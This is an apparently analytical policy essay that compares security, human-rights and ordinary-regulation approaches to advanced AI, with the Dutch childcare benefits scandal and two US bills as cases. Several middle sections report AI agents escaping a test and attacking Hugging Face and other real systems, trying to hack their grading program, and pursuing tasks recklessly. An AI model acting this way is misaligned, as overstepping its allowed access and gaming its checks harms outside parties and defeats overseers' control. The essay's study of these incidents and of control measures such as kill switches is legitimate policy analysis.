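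That same week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an answer, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he proposes slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He says some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

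Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these dangers. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November he outlined laws to go with the plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a general pacing of the frontier.

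Most of these requests resemble what Corry called risk politics. Audits and safety margins are ordinary precautions in other dangerous industries. A legal limit on how fast private companies may improve a product would be much less ordinary, and is probably the closest the company leaders come to asking for an extraordinary measure.

### Where China comes in

Unlike Pachocki, Amodei discusses China, which makes his essay partly a national security argument. He writes that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, both because Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent and because China could use AI to "militarily dominate democracies". According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while continuing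 to deny it advanced chips. In November he called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

In 2025, The Cipher Brief cited expert estimates that Chinese AI was 7 to 10 months behind American AI. If the gap is still about that size, the American companies could use up their whole lead and still not gain the year or two that Amodei wants. The rest of the time would have to come from an agreement with China, which is the part of his plan he has the least power to bring about.

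Chinese officials read the essay as a national security document. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony". Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". Liu meant this as a criticism of Amodei, but Aschenbrenner could make the same point approvingly.

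The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a related objection to an earlier proposal by Amodei, arguing that if the risks are as large as he says, governance cannot be limited to one group of countries. It proposes starting a United Nations process on verification and giving a body with wider legitimacy the power to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This proposal follows more directly from the survival argument than Amodei's plan does, but it would be slower, and Amodei thinks the dangerous period has already begun.

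### Models that attacked real companies

The September warnings followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had told the police about the attack before it knew who was responsible. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited. Observers told Booth that it was the first real case of AI escaping human control, and many called it a "warning shot".

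Other companies had similar incidents. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests.

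Amodei, the most prominent interpreter of the Hugging Face incident, gives two reasons to slow down: the incident and the recent acceleration of AI research. He stresses that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He grants that they hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worries that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This would be a catastrophe, but people could recover from it, so his prediction falls well short of extinction.

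Critics object to the language of rebellion. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what its developers asked and that its way out "was to cheat, basically". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular account of "secret AI civilizations" rising and falling inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reports with approval that the neuroscientist Anil Seth called it dangerously misleading. But Seth agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies must test models far more securely. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further, saying OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents properly.

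Words such as "rogue" may also help OpenAI escape blame. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour, and neglect the managers who decided how to build and test it, may end up helping OpenAI defend itself. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now inquiring into the incident, so the wording could matter in practice. It does not always help the company, however. In a September letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) referred to agents "going rogue" and used the incident to argue for mandatory independent audits.

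The two readings conflict less than their proponents suggest. Much of what survival researchers mean by misalignment is a system that cheats to reach an assigned goal and violates other people's property in the process, and their argument does not require malice. Pachocki notes that OpenAI's agents obeyed the rule against manipulating people but broke others that their training should have taught them, which looks like the patchy generalisation he describes. Better containment would also have prevented the harm. The incidents support the claim that alignment and containment are imperfect, but they provide very little evidence about whether a loss of control could be permanent.

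### What the scenarios assume

Bareis and colleagues argued in 2026 that the scenarios of catastrophe rest on unstated assumptions. Most scenarios do assume that a system will pursue its aims over a long period, that skill with computers will give it power over factories and armies, and that people's defences will not improve at the same rate. Bauschard, writing about the contest with China, points out that a better test score for a model does not produce drones, because someone has to mine the minerals and build the factories. An AI system trying to do without people would also need that physical work done.

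He also found that Amodei's essay changes its assumption about advanced AI halfway through. Amodei treats it as something that may escape human control when he discusses safety, but as an obedient weapon of the Chinese state when he discusses China. Amodei can reply that nobody knows which will happen, so a careful government should prepare for both, and the passage on China does mention both dangers. But the two assumptions support different policies. If nobody can control such a system, China getting it first is about as bad as America getting it first, and the case for an American lead mostly disappears.

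Advocates can defend some of the assumptions better than they could in 2023. The test incidents are evidence that agents will pursue a goal well past the limits their developers intended. Pachocki also writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, which would let them affect the world without a physical body. The September essays largely don't explain how that would lead to lasting power over the physical world. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that extinction is likely than against the case for precaution, which requires only a modest chance of a very bad outcome.

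Another objection is that "general intelligence" is an incoherent idea. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued that even human intelligence is specialised. People are good at the tasks that evolution and upbringing prepared them for and poor at many others. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, there is no single scale on which a machine could overtake humans and keep improving, and "superintelligence" may not refer to anything.

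Pachocki's essay has a good reply to this objection. He grants that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, but says that to be very dangerous an AI "just needs to surpass enough" human abilities. A system that is excellent at finding software flaws and mediocre at everything else can still shut down a hospital. This answers the objection, but someone now has to say which abilities are enough. A disastrous cyberattack probably requires only a few, but ending or ruling humanity must require many more, and nobody has listed those in a form a critic could check.

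### Who gains from the warning

Many critics suspect that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. Saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful and so worth buying, and a market leader that writes the rules tends to write them in its own favor. Higgins thinks journalists accept the AI industry's claims about its own power more readily than they would accept those of almost any other industry.

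The accusation that the warnings are insincere is the weaker version of the criticism. Coxon gave up a job to issue his warning, and wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt". He said that executives and senior researchers usually soften their fears in public, the reverse of what the critics suppose. Many signatories of the 2023 sentence and most of the scientists in the international dialogues were academics with no AI model to sell.

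Karpf (2026) makes a more careful case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He believes that Amodei means what he says, but notes that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require other companies to adopt practices Anthropic already follows. He also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic could stay independent of it. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Karpf thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

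Anthropic has since given the promised access to six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. This meets part of Karpf's complaint, but the evaluators will depend on the company's permission until a legislature requires their presence, a requirement Amodei himself now proposes.

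Having a motive to give a warning doesn't make the warning false. Tobacco companies had strong reasons to deny that smoking caused cancer, and people were right to discount their denials, but it took epidemiology to settle the question. Karpf's argument is strongest on the narrower point that someone can accept that advanced AI may threaten human survival and still refuse to let the companies that build it write the rules.

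## The case for governing AI through ethics and human rights

When an AI system harms someone, people who would govern AI through ethics and human rights ask who is responsible, whether the law allowed the harm and what the injured person can do about it. Many of them accept that future systems could be very dangerous. They object to governments using that possibility to decide which harms to deal with first, and to letting the companies that build AI define the danger.

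### Principles and rights

Policy documents often pair ethics with human rights, but the two work differently. AI ethics relies on principles, which are general statements about good conduct. Companies, governments and professional bodies wrote many of them in the late 2010s. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 sets of guidelines. No principle appeared in all of them, but transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. Even when organisations named the same principle, they differed over what it meant, whom it applied to and how to carry it out.

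Suppose a bank's lending program refuses more women than men. The bank has promised to be fair, but that could mean approving men and women at the same rate, or giving men and women who would repay their loans the same chance of approval. The bank usually can't do both. If a customer thinks it chose the wrong definition, the promise doesn't give her anyone to complain to.

Under human rights law, a person is a rights-holder, and a duty-bearer must respect their rights. The main duty-bearer is the state, which must avoid violating rights itself and protect people from violations by others, including companies. Under the UN's non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should also look for harms in advance, a process called due diligence. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, are absolute. Governments may limit most others if they can show that the limit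 has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, is necessary for that aim and is proportionate to it. If they can't, the person is entitled to a remedy, such as compensation or an order to stop the violation.

In 2020, the District Court of The Hague applied this test to SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from many public agencies to flag people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it ruled that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. The government stopped using SyRI.

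Human rights law also has rules for emergencies. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government may suspend some rights during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It must declare the emergency officially, inform the other parties to the treaty and go no further than the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend the right to life. Rights lawyers can therefore accept some of the extraordinary measures that securitisation theory describes, provided the government justifies each one.

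The UN has begun to apply this body of law to AI in detail. On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council, the UN's main political body for human rights, adopted without a vote its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI. According to the legal scholar Yuval Shany in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the Council named privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and decent work among the rights at risk, and called for due diligence, impact assessments and effective remedies. Shany welcomed the resolution but thought it fell short in several ways. Like the Council's other resolutions, it is not legally binding.

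### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, and up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount owed later, so a family may have to return some of the money. From 2011 the government feared that people were abusing the benefits system, and it adopted harsher and more automated enforcement. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" to score applications.

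Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how the model worked, drawing largely on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority. The model's developers compared correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model then scored each new application by adding up points for whichever of several dozen risk factors applied. It could also learn from experience and change its scoring without anyone reprogramming it. The tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. Families with the highest scores had their payments stopped at once, and their applications went to a civil servant, who could see that the score was high but not why.

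The model treated Dutch citizenship as a risk factor and gave higher scores to applicants who were not citizens. Amnesty International rightly rejected the government's argument that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor, since sorting people by whether they are Dutch is sorting them by nationality. Officials also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it. At least 97% of those applicants were therefore investigated only because they shared a nationality with the people in the alert.

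A civil servant could label a parent a fraudster over any error, however small. A missing signature or a late payment to the childcare provider was enough for the tax authorities to demand back everything the family had received, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let the parent pay in instalments. Poorer families often owed the most because they had received the most. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to seize funds whether or not an accusation was correct. Tens of thousands of parents and children suffered, disproportionately those with low incomes or an immigrant background. Some families lost their homes, and some marriages broke up.

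The authorities breached the right to equal treatment by scoring people on nationality. They also breached the right to an effective remedy, because parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer and so could not defend themselves. The Data Protection Authority found that processing nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory.

The remedies came slowly. In 2017 the National Ombudsman strongly criticised the tax authorities and recommended compensation, but the government ignored the recommendation, which was not binding. Parents complained to the Data Protection Authority the same year, but it did not begin investigating until 2019, and it later said the tax authorities had repeatedly misled it. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The government promised at least €30,000 to every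 parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered nothing for the discrimination itself.

It is hard to say how much of this was the model's fault. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. The repayment rules would have ruined families no matter how officials chose whom to investigate. But the model helped determine which families faced those rules, and neither the families nor the civil servants could examine how it did so.

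A government that saw AI mainly as a contest with an enemy, or as a possible cause of extinction, would have had little reason to examine this model. It added up points, so no rival state would have wanted to steal it, and tests for dangerous abilities would have found none. The harm came from a government using a modest tool on its own residents. The search for enemies may even have made the harm worse, since Dutch officials were already treating benefit fraud as the work of hidden, malicious groups. Amnesty International cites a 2015 Dutch article whose title means "How fraud became the new terrorism".

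Someone worried about human survival can fairly reply that they never offered to fix benefits systems. The scandal shows that a government needs more than a security framing, but it counts against that framing only if attention to enemies and extinction takes something away from people like the Dutch parents. This displacement claim needs separate evidence.

The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia continued to use AI to look for fraud among benefit claimants, with algorithms that appear to flag some groups disproportionately. NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* reports that in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

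### Who did it, and who decides

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause cited a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in support. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied that month. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as marking AI-generated media, but thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" was fearmongering that also advertised the product. They argued that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and listed worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the companies that build these systems to be accountable for what the systems produce.

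Domino and Weedon (2026) similarly complain in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that talk of "rogue" agents after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident drew attention away from the company. The independent investigators treated governance as outside their remit, although they described several human decisions that had contributed to the breach. OpenAI has acknowledged that in May, about two months before it disclosed the incident, one of its teams noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet. That raises the question of who knew and why the experiment went on.

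Domino and Weedon also discuss the June order that led Anthropic to take two models offline. American officials cited national security but gave no clear process or standard of evidence. A rights lawyer would have asked what law the order rested on, whether a narrower order would have been enough and how the people affected could challenge it, and the officials owed answers to those questions even if they were right about the danger.

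*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives the fullest version of the complaint that security talk puts technical experts in charge. It starts from Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal study of risk. Starr separated estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, which is work for engineers, from deciding how much of that harm is acceptable. For example, many people think it is worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same, and an engineer has no special authority on that question. Starr thought that a democracy should leave such decisions to the public's representatives, and that experts who made them themselves were a sign of autocracy.

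Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations now do both jobs, and justify this with claims about an arms race and extinction. They also accuse these groups of taking terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" from safety engineering and loosening their meanings, so that a system can appear to meet a standard it was never tested against. They think this will also damage American security, because the armed forces will come to depend on unreliable systems that an adversary can exploit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* makes the milder complaint that AI risk management is becoming a set of practices that suit large technology companies and their technical staff but do too little to reduce harm.

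The point about who decides is a good one, and people can accept it without doubting the danger. But Khlaaf and Myers West group together people with opposite aims when they describe "AI safety" proponents as trying to speed up the military's adoption of AI. That may fit a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon, but it doesn't fit researchers who have asked for a pause. Circumstances have also changed since April 2025. Pachocki and Amodei both now want governments to help set or enforce limits, which would return some of the decision to elected officials. The limits under discussion still come largely from the companies, though, so a weaker form of the objection still applies.

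*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, explains how talk of extinction could lower the priority given to present victims. It mainly criticises longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. On this view, if a catastrophe would prevent the lives of trillions of future people, even a 1% chance of it outweighs any harm that affects only people alive now. A government that reasoned this way could regard the ruin of 40,000 Dutch parents as negligible. The paper argues that benefits elsewhere cannot cancel out a violation of someone's basic rights. It adds that the 1% is usually an opinion, not a measurement. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk has the same weakness.

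The objection about trillions of future people works against longtermism but doesn't address a large part of the survival case. The expected loss based on Hubinger's estimate counts only people alive today, and they have rights too. AlgorithmWatch also complained that people who talk about superintelligence treat its arrival as inevitable, when societies should be able to choose or refuse it. This described many company leaders reasonably well in 2025. It fits less well now that some are asking for legal speed limits, although Amodei still calls a complete halt infeasible.

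AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously, and most other critics say something similar, but they disagree with survival advocates about where to begin. The AI Now Institute's *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, a response to the extinction warnings of 2023, pointed out that AI already posed economic and physical threats, which fell hardest on society's most vulnerable people. This is still true. In 2023 the critics could also call the other dangers imaginary, but the break-ins of 2026 made that much harder to say about a loss of control, at least on a small scale.

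### Promises, courts and catastrophes

Principles have often failed when they became inconvenient, and a company can change the ones it writes for itself. Google published AI principles in 2018, and Gebru and Mitchell led its AI ethics team. In December 2020 Gebru lost her job in a dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, and the executives who announced the new principles wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI.

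Law is harder to rewrite, but it worked poorly in the Dutch case. The Netherlands had an ombudsman, a data protection authority and a human rights institute, and had signed the relevant treaties. Yet the first serious compensation came about eight years after the model was introduced. Amnesty International concludes that the oversight bodies needed binding powers and the expertise to examine algorithms. That is probably right, but it means the approach depends on institutions that even a rich democracy had not built.

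British legislators reached a similar view of their own country in September 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists problems with existing protections, including a lack of transparency, the difficulty of finding the cause of a harm and the lack of an effective remedy. The committee wants a new AI bill and a single regulator with the power to enforce it. Its chair, Alex Sobel, says in UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country has an approach to AI that is "fit for purpose". Governments also tend to exempt their security services from such rules, as the European Union did in its AI Act.

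A more basic difficulty is that remedies usually come after the harm. The Dutch government could pay €30,000 to each parent because the parents, the courts and the government were all still there. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic that killed a billion people, compensation could not make up for it. Human rights cases also normally begin with a violation of a particular person's rights, and a disaster that hasn't happened yet has no victims to bring a case.

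The right to life gives rights advocates a good answer to part of this, because it obliges states to prevent deaths as well as to refrain from killing. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote that this duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats and that a state can breach it even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar duty in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), holding that Turkey had violated the right to life. Experts had warned that methane could explode at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, but the authorities took no effective action, and in 1993 an explosion killed 39 people in the slum below. If a government's own advisers warn that an AI model could cause mass deaths, a lawyer could make much the same argument before any disaster happens.

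The court has since gone further in a case about a danger that is spread over decades and affects everyone. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), it ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change. It turned away four individual women because they could not show that they were victims in the required sense, but it let their association bring the case. This partly solves the problem of the missing victim. However, the judges could rely on a large body of agreed climate science. Nothing comparable exists for the chance that people will lose control of AI, and a court deciding whether that threat is "reasonably foreseeable" will find experts on both sides.

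The law is also weakest in the United States and China, where it would matter most. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992, but declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts. The European court has no authority over either country. A European government could obey every court ruling and still be unable to stop a dangerous experiment in California or Shenzhen.

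Even so, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, now talks about prevention in much the same terms as the survival camp. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (Katanich, 2026) reports that he said on 7 September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity". UNOG's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update* records him asking for "cast iron guarantees", independent verification and red lines agreed between the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety have made similar requests. But Türk also complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI and that delay benefited the companies and their owners. He treated the danger as something that identifiable people were creating and had a duty to reduce.

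The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the two concerns in another way in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). Most writers on extinction imagine what she calls a decisive risk, in which a very capable system causes a sudden catastrophe. She thinks the risk could also be accumulative. In her example, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights each do limited damage, but together they weaken institutions until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse. AlgorithmWatch describes a similar path, in which violations of rights erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and nobody can deal with a threat to everyone.

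If this is right, a government that ignores rights to concentrate on survival is putting survival at risk too. The argument is plausible, and some states have decayed before they fell. But a prediction of collapse through a long chain of causes is no easier to test than a prediction of sudden takeover, and AlgorithmWatch concedes that its version needs empirical research. Many societies have also endured terrible violations of rights for generations without collapsing.

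Defending rights this way carries a further risk. If equal treatment matters because its loss might help to bring down civilisation, a government that finds an easier way to protect civilisation no longer has that reason to treat people equally. The Dutch parents had a claim against their government even though what it did to them endangered nobody else's survival.

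## The case for ordinary risk regulation

Medicines and aircraft can kill large numbers of people, and governments regulate both without emergency politics. Supporters of ordinary risk regulation would treat advanced AI, including its gravest dangers, the same way. They want licences, compulsory reporting, audits and liability, under ordinary legislation that courts can review. They share the rights advocates' distrust of exceptional powers, but most of their rules would apply before anyone suffers harm.

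### The example of medicines and aircraft

In most countries, a company must show a regulator, through trials, that a new medicine works and is acceptably safe before selling it. After approval, the company must report serious side effects, and the regulator can take the medicine off the market. In aviation, a manufacturer needs a certificate for each design, and pilots and airlines need licences. In the United States, a separate agency investigates crashes so the regulator does not judge its own mistakes. Injured people can also sue, which gives companies and their insurers another reason to be careful.

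Ordinary regulators can take drastic action without anyone having to describe a risk as a threat to the nation's survival. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the American regulator kept it grounded for 20 months. The case also shows how ordinary regulation can fail, because the American regulator had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work.

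The standards can also be very strict, so ordinary regulation is not always the moderate option. The designers of a large airliner must show that any failure likely to destroy it is extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model, because developers learn what a model can do mostly by experiment. If a regulator accepted Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, the work could not continue under any standard from aviation or medicine. Khlaaf and Myers West similarly argue that many AI systems would be too unsafe and insecure for military use under long-established principles of safety engineering.

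The effect of risk regulation depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must prove that its product is safe. If an AI regulator instead had to prove that a model was dangerous, companies could release almost anything while the science remained unsettled.

The comparison with medicines is weakest on testing. A medicine has approved uses, and a trial can measure how well it works for them, but a general-purpose AI model has no fixed use, and its developer may keep changing it after release. A model can also do harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

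### AI as a normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", a well-known essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AI as an emergency. They call AI normal because they think people will adopt it gradually and can control it through familiar institutions. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill people and safety rules already exist. Slow adoption would give governments time to learn.

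They also doubt that a developer can make a model safe by working on the model alone. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief after passwords, so it makes more sense to put defences where the email arrives. In general they favour resilience, society's ability to absorb accidents and attacks and recover from them. They are wary of policies that limit who can have powerful AI, including licences to build it. Such licences would concentrate AI in a few companies, and a flaw in a model that everyone relied on would then affect everyone. Supporters of ordinary regulation disagree about licensing, one of its main tools, because those who hold up medicines as the example usually want some form of it.

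In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with several of the people who wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The two groups still disagreed about how soon that could happen. But they agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that transparency, auditing and incident reporting would be useful now. So Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends on a forecast, although the case for some of the policies they support does not.

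The original essay predicted slow adoption, not slow invention, so the progress of 2026 doesn't by itself refute it. But two of its arguments now look weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor thought there were relatively few real-world tasks at which AI could far surpass people, but Pachocki says models are becoming superhuman at hacking, which is an important exception. Slow adoption also protects the public only from products. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a developer's own test, so customers could not have prevented it by being cautious.

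The essay's practical advice has held up better. It recommended standard computer-security methods, such as giving a system only the access it needs, and OpenAI's critics say the company failed in this area.

### Counting the words in official texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also prefer managing risks to declaring emergencies, and they tried to measure how much American texts do each. They chose 25 texts by government bodies, by technical organisations and experts, and by two news outlets, CNN and the *New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They drew the first codes from securitisation theory and added others after reading the texts once. They counted how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together.

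The study's clearest contrast is between President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In the order, "regulation" made up 20.32% of the codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In the commission's report, the shares were 3.34% and 10.67%. According to the study's references, this was the commission's 2019 interim report, in which the researchers counted 696 mentions of China. "Militarization" had a still higher share, 43.7%, in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, used neither threat nor risk language.

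Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the contrast mainly to the institutions' different jobs. They also noticed that most of the texts about threats came from President Trump's first term and most of the texts about risks came from President Biden's term. But one of Trump's orders did not fit the pattern, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

The raw totals can't be compared directly because "risk" appeared about three times as often as "threat". "Regulation" appeared alongside "risk" 66 times and alongside "threat" 7 times, which is 5.8% and 1.8% relative to how common each word was. Regulation was therefore more closely associated with risk than with threat. "Militarization" accompanied "risk" and "threat" at similar rates, 2.4% and 2.9%, but accompanied "adversary" at 7.1%. In these texts, military language was associated much more with naming an enemy than with mentioning a threat.

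The study's sample is small and hand-picked, and the researchers report no check on whether a second reader would have applied the same codes. A national security commission can also be expected to write about the armed forces. Above all, the counts measure the documents' wording, not their effects. Biden's order, for example, reads more like ordinary regulation than the other texts in the contrast. But its main duty for AI developers, to report on their training runs and safety tests, took its legal force from the Defense Production Act, a security law that Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War.

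Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that such reporting needs no securitisation, since it is standard practice in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries. They think that a system in which governments registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above a certain level of ability probably would need it. But such a system does not seem to need securitisation either, since regulators already register and monitor every prescription medicine under ordinary legislation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also warn that permanent risk management can make insecurity seem normal and encourage people to monitor their own behaviour.

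### The choice before Congress

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would put different departments in charge of the most advanced AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) calls it a "risk-based framework". The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would amend the law that governs the Department of Homeland Security.

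The FRONTIER Act is the closer of the two to ordinary regulation. Larger developers would have more duties than smaller ones, and government-licensed verifiers would check their work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as any business that has trained such a model or started to. This covers companies before they release anything, which matters after an incident that began in a test. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold can soon stop covering the most capable models.

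Trahan said her bill would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Her bill differs less from Reps. Lieu and Moran's bill than that suggests. Under Trahan's bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model in an emergency, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describe an equivalent power in the Lieu and Moran bill.

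| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead department | Commerce | Homeland Security, consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Main duties of developers | Publish risk plans, undergo independent audits, report incidents | Keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model |
| When the government could stop a model | When it poses an imminent catastrophic risk | After an incident such as a loss of control |
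| Amount of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct |

Both bills would use an ordinary statute to give a cabinet secretary the power to stop a model, and they differ mainly in their other provisions. Under the FRONTIER Act, audits and published plans would give outsiders regular information about the companies, and suspending a model would be a last resort. The Kill Switch Act deals mostly with the power to stop a model. Under either bill, companies would need a working off switch so that they could carry out an order to suspend a model.

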